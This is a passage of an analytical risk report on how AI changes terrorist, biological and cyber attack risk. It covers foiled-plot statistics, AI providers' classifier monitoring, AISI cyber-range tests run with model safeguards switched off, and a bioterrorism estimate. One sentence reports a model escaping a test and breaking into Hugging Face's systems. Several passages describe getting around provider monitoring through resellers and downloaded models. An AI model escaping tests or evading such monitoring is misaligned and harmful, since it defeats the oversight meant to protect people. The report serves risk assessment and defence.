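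When ability varies, helping people past the early steps may achieve less than multiplying the odds at each step suggests. In the earlier example of 20 steps and one able attacker in a hundred, if AI got everybody through the first ten steps, the chance of finishing would only about double, from one in 279 to one in 146. The able people would mostly have passed the early steps anyway, and the others would still fail the later ones. If the steps were independent, with even odds at each, the chance would rise about a thousandfold.

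The danger is much greater if AI makes people more able at every step. If everyone had the able group's 95 percent chance at each of the 20 steps, 36 percent of attackers would succeed, a hundred times as many as without AI.

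## How many plots are stopped before they are carried out

Police, relatives and bystanders have stopped between a third and four fifths of the terrorist and mass-casualty plots that researchers and officials have counted in the United States and Europe. The share depends on the country, the years and what counts as a plot. Even the highest figure is far below the 99.5 percent that defenses need in the worked example. None of these figures measures r directly, because r covers only attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

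### Counts of foiled plots

Researchers began counting foiled plots fairly recently. In *The Plots that Failed* (2011), Erik Dahl of the US Naval Postgraduate School found no major study of failed attacks and no unclassified attempt to list them all. He later helped compile such a list for START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) covers 121 plots and counts a plot as foiled if anyone intervened, including family members and passersby.

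*The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023), from the same center, counts plots by people of any ideology who had radicalized in the United States, so it leaves out the September 11 hijackers. It counts a plot as foiled only if police broke it up before the plotters tried to use a weapon. A mass-casualty plot is one meant to kill or injure at least four people.

Two other American counts include attackers with no political motive. RAND's *About the Mass Attacks Defense Toolkit* describes a collection of 640 attacks and plots that endangered, or were meant to endanger, four or more people in a public place. *Averting Tragedy* compares 194 averted mass public shootings with 97 completed ones.

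| What was counted | Period | Share stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jihadist plots against the United States | 1993–2017 | 82%, some only partly | START |
| Mass-casualty plots by American extremists | 1990–2021 | 64% | Jensen and colleagues |
| Mass attacks in American public places, any motive | 1995–2020 | over half | RAND |
| American mass public shootings | 2000–2019 | 67% | *Averting Tragedy* |
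| Terrorist attacks in the European Union | 2025 | 44% | Europol |
| The same | 2024 | 33% | Europol |

RAND's figure, from an article that Giving Compass excerpted, is not a true rate. The researchers deliberately collected more cases from recent years, and they found so many credible threats against schools that they stopped before collecting them all.

The European shares are low partly because Europol, the EU's police agency, counts attacks on property. According to its *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2026* (2026), 22 of the 45 attacks in 2025 were completed, 20 were foiled and three failed. Left-wing and anarchist groups carried out 11 of the completed attacks, mostly on buildings and vehicles, without hurting anyone, and were behind one of the failed attacks. Excluding those 12 cases, the authorities foiled 20 of 33 attacks, or 61 percent. In 2024, 34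 attacks were completed, 19 were foiled and five failed, according to Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2025* (2025).

In Britain, the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, said in October 2024 that his service and the police had disrupted 43 late-stage plots since March 2017. About fifteen attacks went ahead in those years, so they stopped roughly three quarters of late-stage plots. He did not count plots they broke up earlier.

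In the United States, the share of all extremist plots that were foiled rose from 41 percent in the 1990s to 56 percent in 2011–2021. Jensen and colleagues attribute the change partly to a shift toward mass-casualty plots, which usually fail, and partly to the expansion of federal policing after September 11. The FBI had 35 joint terrorism task forces before the attacks and now has more than 200.

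### How plots come to light

Members of the public uncovered the largest share of foiled plots in the broader American data. Jensen and colleagues trace 33 percent of foiled mass-casualty plots to tips from the community and about 10 percent to tips from family and friends. Informants and undercover officers account for 25 percent, separate criminal investigations for 14 percent, social media for 10 percent and tips from banks for 0.2 percent. Purchases rarely expose a planned shooting, since buying a gun in the United States is usually legal and unremarkable.

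Police found jihadist plots differently. In START's data, surveillance was the main means of foiling 36 percent of them, informants 29 percent, and family tips only 3 percent. The FBI concentrated on jihadists after 2001, so these figures reflect policing by people who already knew which circles to watch. Police may not have that advantage with a biology student who belongs to no movement.

Many plots are discovered through *leakage*, in which a plotter reveals the intention to attack, either openly or through hints and threats. The Office of Justice Programs' *Protecting Against Mass Attacks* credits public reporting with almost two thirds of the foiled plots in the RAND collection. In 2018, for example, a woman in Everett, Washington, found a detailed plan for a school shooting in her grandson's notebook and called for help. The US Secret Service studied 67 school plots and found that 75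 percent were discovered because the plotter had communicated the plan, according to WXYZ's *Inside the Secret Service study that analyzed school attack plots*. About 16 percent of the plotters had tried to recruit others.

These samples exaggerate how often plotters talk, because most of the plots were included as a result of someone talking. Plotters who talk also aren't always discovered. *Assessing Leakage-Based Mass Shooting Prevention* (Silva and Greene-Colozzi, 2024) compared foiled shootings with completed ones in which the attacker had also revealed the plan.

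Jensen and colleagues found that a tip from a bystander or the presence of an informant lowered a plot's likelihood of success by more than 90 percent. The true effect is probably smaller, because a tip that led to an arrest appears in court records and the news, while a tip that police ignored may never become public.

The attackers who matter most here are also likely to leak their plans less often. A patient adult has less reason to talk than a teenager who wants attention. Theodore Kaczynski mailed bombs for 17 years, and the FBI identified him only after his brother recognized the ideas in a manifesto that Kaczynski had insisted newspapers publish.

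### Lone attackers and long projects

START found that lone wolves, people who plotted without outside guidance or face-to-face contact with sympathizers, accounted for only 14 percent of plots but succeeded much more often than teams. Of the definite and possible lone wolves, 63.2 percent had some success, which is consistent with 12 of 19 cases. Only 25 of the 121 plots had any success, so that would leave 13 successes among the other 102, or about one in eight.

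Two thirds of the plots involved one person, and most of those failed. Plotters' contact with other people, some of whom were informants, seems to have contributed to their failure. Jensen and colleagues, however, found that plotters with more ties to other extremists succeeded more often. Their data include property crimes, which usually succeed, and contacts may also supply skills or weapons.

Of the 114 jihadist plots for which START could establish the stage of discovery, authorities learned of 61, more than half, when the plotter had only communicated an intention. They discovered only 13 while the plotter was acquiring the means to attack, and 30 during the attack itself. When a plotter says nothing at the beginning, police have often had no later opportunity to discover the plot before the attack.

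Plots that take longer to prepare should give others more chances to discover them. Jensen and colleagues argue that plots involving explosives and toxic agents are more likely to be noticed because plotters need extensive planning to acquire, assemble and store the materials. A gunman may need only a target. If police had a 10 percent chance of discovering a plot in each month of preparation, they would stop 10 percent of plots that take one month and 72 percent of plots that take a year.

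By this reasoning, a biological attack is more likely to be discovered beforehand than a shooting, but AI could reduce that likelihood by shortening the project. If it cut a project from twelve months to four, the chance of discovery would fall from 72 to 34 percent. If one plotter in ten also gave up each month, as in the previous section's example, the share who kept going and escaped discovery would rise from 8 to 43 percent.

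AI could also replace accomplices, any of whom might reveal the plot. If each of five accomplices independently has a 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent. An attacker who gets the same expertise from a model on a private computer avoids that risk.

### Why the measured share may be wrong

All these studies rely on public sources, which miss some successful interventions. Police may jail a plotter on an unrelated charge, a family may get a troubled son into treatment, or an intelligence service may keep an operation secret. The true share of plots stopped could therefore be higher than the measured share. Unrecorded plotters who gave up don't affect r, because their attempts would not have succeeded anyway.

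Other errors make the measured share too high. Some people imprisoned for plotting would never have attacked. RAND's researchers had a separate category for suspects who turned out not to be planning anything, but they did not put anyone who had accepted a plea bargain in it. A person who pleaded guilty to avoid a long sentence therefore counts as a plotter, even if the plan was only talk.

Sting operations raise the same doubt. In 12 of the jihadist plots that the authorities knew about from the beginning, the plotter got as far as carrying out the attack. In most of these, undercover officers had supplied a fake weapon and waited for the plotter to use it. Critics call this entrapment, and nobody can tell how many of these plotters would otherwise have found a real weapon. Removing the roughly 27 plots foiled mainly by an informant lowers the share foiled only from 82 to 77 percent, but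 most of the remaining cases also involved surveillance or informants at an early stage.

The most serious error is to count plots that police stopped, but that would have failed anyway, toward both r and s. The same failures then reduce the estimated risk twice.

In the data of Jensen and colleagues, police foiled 63.8 percent of the mass-casualty plots, and 9.1 percent ended with four or more people dead or injured. About one in four of the plots that police did not foil therefore reached that threshold. Policing has an r of 64 percent only if the foiled plots would have reached it at the same rate.

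Police may catch careless plotters more easily, in which case the foiled plots would have been less likely to succeed than the ones carried out. Or police may concentrate on the most dangerous groups. The table shows both possibilities for the worked example, in which two successful attacks are expected in ten years without defenses and the allowed risk is 1 percent.

| How often foiled plots would have succeeded, compared with the rest | r from policing | Chance of a successful attack in ten years, with policing alone | Share of the remainder that other defenses must stop |
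|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth as often | 26% | 77% | 99.3% |
| Half as often | 47% | 65% | 99.1% |
| Equally often | 64% | 52% | 98.6% |
| Twice as often | 78% | 36% | 97.7% |

### What policing adds to r

The second and third rows seem the most plausible, because the typical foiled plotter talked too much or asked an undercover officer for a bomb. An r of 64 percent is less than half a nine, while the example requires 2.3 nines. If policing at that level were the only defense, it would keep the risk under the limit only with fewer than about 14,000 capable actors, compared with 5,000 without any defenses.

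Righetti makes a similar judgment in GovAI's report on bioterrorism, without using these databases. His summary table lists the share of would-be virus makers who "would still be caught or stopped" as 67 percent for laboratory biologists with doctorates and 33 percent for everyone else. The totals in the table fit better if these are the shares who get through. Either way, the chance of stopping an attacker is between one third and two thirds. Righetti leaves these shares unchanged in the scenario with more capable AI, although he worries that such AI could help attackers avoid the police.

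An estimate based mostly on shootings and bombings may not apply to biological attacks. A project that needs months, a workspace and unusual supplies gives police more time to discover it, and suppliers may notice an odd order. But a neighbor who would report a pile of guns may see nothing strange in laboratory equipment, and few police officers have investigated a biological plot.

### When the fear of being caught reduces attempts

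Policing can also discourage people from starting attempts, which lowers q. In the worked example, halving q would lower the required reliability from 99.5 to 99 percent. Deterrence works on people who want to stay alive and free and who expect the police to identify them, and many mass attackers meet neither condition.

CNA's *Trends and Recommendations Mass Public Shootings* (2026) reports that 35.5 percent of mass public shooters killed themselves during the attack and another 20 percent provoked the police into killing them. Prison was no threat to most of the shooters. The figures show that people who go on to attack are hard to deter, but they don't show how many others fear of prison stopped, because those people never became shooters.

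Some attackers who want to die in a massacre may still fear being arrested before they can carry it out. If they believe that a complicated plot will probably be discovered, they have a reason to choose a simpler one. The share of American extremist plots involving explosives fell from nearly half in 2001–2010 to 31.5 percent in the following decade, while the use of firearms nearly doubled. Jensen and colleagues point mainly to how easy guns are to get, but plotters may also have learned that police find bomb makers.

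The threat of punishment is also weaker when investigators cannot identify the attacker. The FBI took almost seven years to name Bruce Ivins as the sender of the anthrax letters, and health officials in Oregon took a year to learn that the 1984 food poisoning was deliberate. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, so the threat of punishment would do little to deter an attacker who expects doctors to mistake the outbreak for a natural one.

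### What AI companies can see

Someone who asks an AI model on a company's servers for help with an attack reveals the plan to the company, which can refuse, close the account or tell the police. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a team that looks for suspicious activity using detection software, its own enforcement staff and outside intelligence, and then tries to work out who is responsible.

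Anthropic published five biological cases in September 2026. In one of them, from May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. Investigators traced the request to a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to American models from countries where Anthropic does not operate. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed other AI developers and government authorities. The operator was back within days, and the service began sending sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

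In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu in mammals. The classifiers kept that work on Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judged gave mostly clerical help. In the other three cases, the classifiers stopped little or nothing. One user drafted a whole grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, and two others worked on venoms and toxins. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices from getting known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and the research in these three cases fell outside that scope.

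Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm, so the five cases shouldn't be counted as foiled plots. They are better evidence of what a provider can notice than of what it can stop. A ban delayed the first operator by a few days. Stopping the work would have required a government able and willing to act in the country concerned, and Anthropic has not published what the authorities did with its information.

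The company adds that users who openly state a wish to do harm are often unsophisticated, because more capable people hide their purpose behind plausible research. Monitoring therefore works best on careless people, as does policing that relies on leakage. However, the argument about widespread capability is mainly about novices who depend on AI at every step. They have the most questions to ask and the least practice at making them look innocent, so monitoring may work better on them than on trained virologists.

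A company cannot monitor a model that runs on somebody else's computer. If monitoring caught 80 percent of the attackers who used company servers, and half of all attackers used them, it would catch 40 percent of all attackers. If only one in ten used them, it would catch 8 percent. Attackers who know about the monitoring will prefer models they can run themselves, and the best downloadable models are only months behind the best that companies offer.

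Kaelber (2026), who uses AI in bioengineering, argues in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that chatbots are not the most important AI tools for designing biological agents, so stronger safeguards on them would probably do less against biological threats than against cyberattacks. He also argues that attackers who use AI still need essential supplies. Even an attacker with a private model has to buy them, and sellers can report suspicious orders.

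### The cost of stopping more plots

American authorities already look into far more people than they charge. A RAND study of jihadist terrorism in the fifteen years after September 11 counted an average of 11 people a year who carried out attacks or were arrested for plotting them. Over the same years, officials said they had followed up hundreds of thousands of tips. Even if the total was only 200,000, that would be about 1,200 tips for each attacker or plotter.

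More recently, according to Jensen and colleagues, the FBI had over 3,000 open terrorism investigations, many of which would never lead to an attempted attack. By comparison, ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) identified 74 extremist attacks and plots in 2025, involving 92 people.

Finding plotters who tell nobody would require screening people who have shown no sign of planning an attack, and false alarms would far outnumber real plotters. If a program screened 10 million capable people and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, investigators would have to clear about 10,000 innocent people, more than three times the FBI's open terrorism caseload. If it wrongly flagged one in a hundred, they would have to clear about 100,000.

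Such programs affect some groups more than others. Of the 316 plots that police foiled with informants or undercover officers, 41.8 percent involved jihadists, and fewer than a quarter involved anti-government or white supremacist extremists. Jensen and colleagues say this lends some support to critics who accuse the police of singling out religious and ethnic minorities. A community that feels watched may also stop calling the police, and community tips uncover more plots than any other source.

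AI companies face a similar trade-off over their records. They offer to keep no copies of some business customers' conversations, which protects medical and commercial secrets but also hid part of the activity in Anthropic's first case. Anthropic now argues that to provide its most capable biology models safely, it will need to check who users are and where they work, and to retain some data.

That would make millions of people's conversations accessible to company investigators, thieves and governments in order to find very few attackers. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025 for violations of all kinds.

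## How AI changes the number of attempts per attacker

Most of the estimates so far have used one attempt per attacker per year, which is reasonable when a person has to do the work by hand. But someone running a hundred AI agents can attack a hundred computer networks at once, and the number of attackers is then a poor estimate of the number of attempts. In the formula for required reliability, a tenfold rise in k, the yearly attempts per attacker, adds a nine to the requirement, just as a tenfold rise in attackers does.

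### SaferAI's nine models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research group SaferAI, is one of the first systematic efforts to quantify this. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateurs' phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage in dollars from each success. The number of attackers corresponds to N × q, and the chance of success combines s with the effect of the victim's defenses.

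The researchers first used threat reports and past cases to estimate the losses to expect without AI. Then they asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model able to solve a given test problem. The problems came from a collection of hacking-competition puzzles and a collection of real software flaws. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited gave estimates, discussed them and revised them, but only for ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. A simulation then combined the estimates into a range of yearly losses.

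With AI as capable as the best models of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and top-level espionage. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker, but part of the fall is an artifact. The experts often gave narrower ranges than they did in the estimates without AI, which cut off the highest values and lowered the average.

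No single factor explained the rise in losses across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts reasoned that more attacks draw more police attention and that attackers lack the infrastructure to run them. A factor can still grow substantially without being the largest contributor. Murray and colleagues attributed the rise to each factor in proportion to the logarithm of its increase, so if AI doubled the number of attempts and quadrupled the chance of success, losses would rise eightfold and a third of the rise would be attributed to the extra attempts.

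The result about attempts is less reliable than the others. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or attempts, were often lower, by up to 70 percent. The human experts expected a much larger rise in total losses than the simulated experts did. The human experts also disagreed widely with one another about quantities, and one gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting value.

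Both groups are hard to check. Attackers don't publish how often they try, and victims report only the attacks they notice. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the SaferAI team acknowledges that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI. The cyber models also leave out defenders' responses and assume attackers can use AI without restrictions. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and the AI models they had in mind are now more than a year old.

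### What one try costs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network in these tests. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10.

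AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

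*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network was small and had no real users, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Automated protection software was running, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding, so the results show what these models can do without active defenders.

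Attempts have become cheap. At the median price, $10,000 buys about 60 runs. One agent working around the clock could finish about 570 runs in a year for roughly $96,000, and someone with more money could run many agents at once. These figures cover only the use of the model. An attacker also has to choose victims, avoid detection, and make use of the access.

Members of the public can't use GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, so the cost of running models that anybody can download matters more for most attackers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long run on the April network at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these models finished the attack, and the cheapest got the least far. The leading open models trailed the closed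 ones by four to seven months on such tests. If that gap held, people could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027, although AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability.

### Campaigns that AI has run

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations, and had broken into a few of them. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls this the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI, and adds two cases from the summer of 2026. In one, suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country. In the other, a model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging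 Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody intended that intrusion, so it doesn't belong in an estimate of malicious attempts. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has an interest in alarming its readers, but the basic facts of the espionage campaign come from Anthropic.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 software makers were releasing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. By November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or with model access from illegal resellers. They reportedly used one of these hacking programs in an intrusion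 at the European Commission in October.

The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get, but that speed, persistence and cost had changed. This suggests that k rose more than N. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase the speed and scale of attacks without much changing what attackers want. None of these reports gives separate counts of attackers and attempts, so they can't provide a value for k. The 2025 campaign does offer one example, in which a single group had about 30 targets.

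### When a thousand tries count as one

If each try has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the probability that 1,000 independent tries all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. The attacker therefore has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

If every try instead depends on the same fact, such as whether the victim has repaired one particular flaw, then either all 1,000 tries succeed or all fail, and the chance of any success stays at 0.1 percent. The average number of successes is one in both cases, so an analyst who knows only the average can't tell them apart.

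Most real cases fall somewhere between, and it helps to ask how many independent tries the 1,000 are worth.

| How the 1,000 tries are related | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| All share one fate | 0.1% |
| Ten groups of 100, each group sharing a fate | 1.0% |
| 100 groups of ten, each group sharing a fate | 9.5% |
| All independent | 63% |
| Independent, with the chance rising steadily from 0.1% to 1.1% as the attacker learns | 99.8% |

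More attempts per attacker can greatly raise the reliability that defenses need. If each attacker in the worked example made 1,000 independent attempts instead of one, the required reliability would rise from 99.5 percent to 99.9995 percent. If each attacker's attempts all succeeded or failed together, it would stay at 99.5 percent. But if those attempts targeted different victims, the rare success would hit all of them at once.

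Whether more attempts help depends mostly on why attempts fail. Repetition helps when failure is due to chance, but not when the attacker lacks a necessary ability or can't find a weakness in the target. AISI's tests include both patterns. On the April network, chance played a part, since the same model sometimes succeeded and sometimes didn't. At 3 successes in 10, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 83 percent of the time. On Zero Energy, one model always failed and two always succeeded, which looks more like a threshold of ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar pattern in tests against real software and hardware. The model succeeded on 63 percent of easy challenges and 39 percent of hard ones, but on none in the most difficult group.

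Small tests can't show whether a model that fails would keep failing with more attempts. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 0.1 percent chance of breaking into Zero Energy on each run, a dozen runs would all fail almost 99 percent of the time. An attacker who could afford 1,000 runs would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Extra tries also help more when an attacker can spread them across many targets. Suppose one network in a hundred has a weakness that gives each try a 10 percent chance of success, and the other 99 are secure. The average chance per try is again 0.1 percent. An attacker who makes 1,000 tries against one network has a 1 percent chance of getting in, because that network is probably secure. An attacker who tries 1,000 different networks once each has a 63 percent chance of getting into at least one. Criminals who will take money from anybody can spread their tries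 across many networks. Somebody who wants to shut down one country's electricity supply has few targets and must keep trying to get past the same defenses, so extra tries help much less. Estimates of k from ordinary cybercrime therefore probably exaggerate the danger of the rarer attacks that could cause mass harm.

A thousand agents that run the same model with the same instructions will tend to make the same mistakes, while agents that use several models and plans will fail for different reasons. Learning from failed attempts helps the attacker even more, as in the last row of the table. The NCSC noted that the new tools learn instantly from their failures. A human team repeating an attack by hand learns more slowly.

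### Why physical attacks allow few tries

Attacks in the physical world use up materials, take months and expose the attacker each time. Theodore Kaczynski, working alone and full time, mailed or planted 16 bombs in 17 years, about one a year. AI could shorten the planning, but planning is only part of the work. Suppose a biological project takes three months at a computer and nine in a laboratory. If AI eliminated the computer work, an attacker who started again after each failure could try four times in three years instead of three times, and k would rise only from 1 to 1.33.

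Each extra attempt gives other people another chance to notice the plot. The outcomes of physical attempts are also often linked, as when Aum Shinrikyo kept failing with biological weapons because the group lacked the same skill each time.

For biological attacks, one or two attempts per attacker a year is a reasonable starting value for k, and AI matters more through N and s. That value could be higher if automated laboratories, like the one at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, let one person run many experiments in parallel, or if an organization with several teams made several attempts at once, as states have done.

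### How more tries can help defenders

An attacker who tries more often is also easier to notice. The NCSC described the AI-run attacks of late 2026 as noisy and easy to detect, though it warned that future tools might be stealthier. Suppose each try has a 0.1 percent chance of success and a 1 percent chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. Each try is ten times as likely to alert defenders as to succeed, so the attacker's overall chance of success is at most about 9 percent, however many tries are planned. If the chance of alerting defenders were also 0.1 percent, an attacker planning 1,000 tries would have a 43 percent chance of success.

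This protection depends on a quick response. If the attacker could make another 100 tries between the alarm and the response, the chance of success would rise from 9 to about 18 percent. If the attacker could launch all 1,000 tries before any response, the chance would again be 63 percent. An attacker who spreads tries over many victims also avoids much of this protection, unless the victims warn each other.

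Companies that provide AI models benefit from the same effect. If a provider noticed only 1 percent of malicious runs, it would have a 63 percent chance of noticing at least one of 100, and it could then close the account. This advantage is weaker when resellers mix many customers' requests together, and it doesn't apply to downloaded models.

Defenders can also run AI attackers against their own networks. If a network had ten ways in and each run found one, a company that fixed the flaw after each run would close all ten for about $1,700 of model use at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. Repairs work especially well against large numbers of attempts that rely on the same flaw, since one fix defeats them all. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), NCSC head Richard Horne says that the developers of Linux, an operating system that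 runs much of the internet, repaired more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month.

However, a fix protects only the people who install it, and many organizations take weeks or longer to do so. In September, NCSC official Dave Chismon argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little when an agent makes a mistake, but a hospital could lose access to its patients' records if a defensive agent wrongly shut a system down. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says defenders can still do a lot with AI, and Chismon expected their disadvantage to last at least in the short term.

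## A full worked estimate for lone attackers and epidemics

Luca Righetti's 2025 GovAI report estimates, step by step, the risk that a single person or very small group makes a virus, releases it and starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. Righetti wanted to turn test results into estimates of risk, such as how many more epidemics a government should expect if a trial showed that an AI model enabled an extra tenth of science graduates to make a virus.

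He multiplies six numbers:

people × laboratory success × operational success × radicalization × escalation × deaths

The first three give the number of people who could carry out the attack. Laboratory success is the chance of making a known virus in a working laboratory with no police interference. Operational success is the chance that somebody who can do that would also get the materials, set up a laboratory, avoid the police and release the virus. Radicalization is the share of people who put at least a month of serious effort into such an attack in a given year, so it corresponds to q. Escalation is the chance that a release kills 10,000 people or more. Righetti's estimate has no factor for k, so each attacker makes one attempt.

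A hundred people who each have a 1 percent chance of success count as one capable person in this model, so N already accounts for attackers' failures in making and releasing the virus.

### The inputs

Righetti divides the population into laboratory biologists with doctorates, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everybody else. To estimate the number of biologists, he starts with the roughly 2,600 Americans who earn a relevant doctorate each year. He multiplies this by 16 years of graduates, which is less than a full career because older classes were smaller and their skills may be out of date. He then multiplies by 0.6 for the share who could afford the equipment and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. The result is a little under 100,000 biologists, which he raises to 150,000 after checking it against private sources.

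The table shows his inputs for today and for a future in which AI coaches attackers.

| Input | Biology PhDs, today | STEM graduates, today | Others, today | Biology PhDs, with AI | STEM graduates, with AI | Others, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.05% | 40% | 11% | 1% |
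| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Yearly rate of intent, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The probability of escalation is 20 percent in both cases. Righetti estimates a 40 percent chance that at least one known virus could cause an epidemic, a 50 percent chance that the attacker chooses one that could, and an 80 percent chance that it then spreads despite countermeasures. These multiply to 16 percent, which he rounds up to 20. He assumes an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, based on natural epidemics.

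Righetti estimates that about 30,000 biologists would succeed in the laboratory, compared with Esvelt's 5,000, because he includes people who could pick up the skills with practice.

The AI scenario depends on two hypothetical test results. In the first, a randomized trial gives STEM graduates three months and $100,000 to make a virus about as complex as influenza, and AI raises the share who succeed by 10 percentage points. In the second, graduates use AI to write attack plans, which national security judges give an average score of 7 out of 9. Teams using only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the biologists' chance of success in the laboratory and that more people would try if they expected to succeed.

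### How long attackers keep trying

Someone who works on a virus for a year is more likely to succeed than someone who gives up after a month, so Righetti needed to estimate how long attackers would persist. He concluded that about half of them drop out whenever the time required doubles. Of 100 people who put in at least a month, about 32 last three months, 16 last six months, eight last a year and four last two years.

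The evidence is thin. Rose Hadshar, who did much of this analysis, used public reports to estimate how long plotters had worked in 13 cases involving chemical, biological or similar weapons and in 14 lone-wolf plots, mostly with explosives. At least 23 percent of the first group lasted a year, compared with only 7 percent of the second. Police arrested many of the plotters, so the figures may understate how long they would have continued. As a sanity check, Righetti also looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses, though diets are a poor guide to terrorist plots. All the sources fit a curve of roughly this shape.

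STEM graduates have only a 1 percent chance of laboratory success because most quit early. In a survey that Righetti used, the median respondent estimated that a graduate would have a 0.8 percent chance of success after three months, 3.5 percent after six and 7 percent after twelve. Of 100 attackers who start, 16 quit between three and six months, eight quit between six and twelve, and eight continue past twelve. Multiplying the size of each group by the chance of success at the last of these points it reached gives 0.13, 0.28 and 0.56 successes, or about one in total. More than half of the expected successes come from the eight who continue past twelve months.

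An AI model that only helped patient attackers would therefore add little risk, since few people are patient. It would add much more if it let people do in three months what now takes a year.

The same curve casts doubt on the 11 percent in Righetti's AI scenario. He adds the trial's 10 percentage points to the laboratory success rate of everyone who puts in a month. But trial participants are paid to stay for three months, and he estimates that only 32 percent of real attackers would last that long. If only that 32 percent gained the 10 points, the average gain for the whole group would be about three points. The true gain could be larger, because AI might also help people who quit earlier, and those who stay longer might gain more than the trial shows.

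### How many would try

Radicalization is the least certain input. Righetti estimated it in several ways, and the results differ enormously.

One way to estimate how many people would try is to count past plots. The University of Maryland database has 13 cases since 1993 of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins. Where the plotters' education is known, at least half had a degree, which suggests six or seven of the 13 did. Six or seven cases among 21 million graduates over thirty years is about 0.01 per million graduates per year. That could be too high, because some of these people would never have wanted an epidemic, or too low, because many plots never become public. For example, the United States has had about eight public ricin incidents this century, roughly one every three years, but some experts told Righetti that the true number of people intending to use ricin was more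 than ten a year.

He also compared epidemic terrorism with plots to assassinate American presidents. The main text gives a rate of 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million, which seems to be a slip. The appendix gives one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million. The appendix is right, because the 32 plots were spread over more than 13 billion person-years (an average of 175 million adults over nearly eighty years), so the rate in the main text is 32 times too high.

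A third method starts with the number of people who hold beliefs, such as hatred of humanity, that might justify an epidemic. Righetti used online forum sizes and internet search volumes to estimate that about 450,000 Americans do. He then estimated what share hold an extreme version of these beliefs, how often extremists in other movements turn violent, and how many of the violent ones would choose an epidemic. The median result was one attempt every ten years among 210 million Americans, or about 0.0005 per million people per year.

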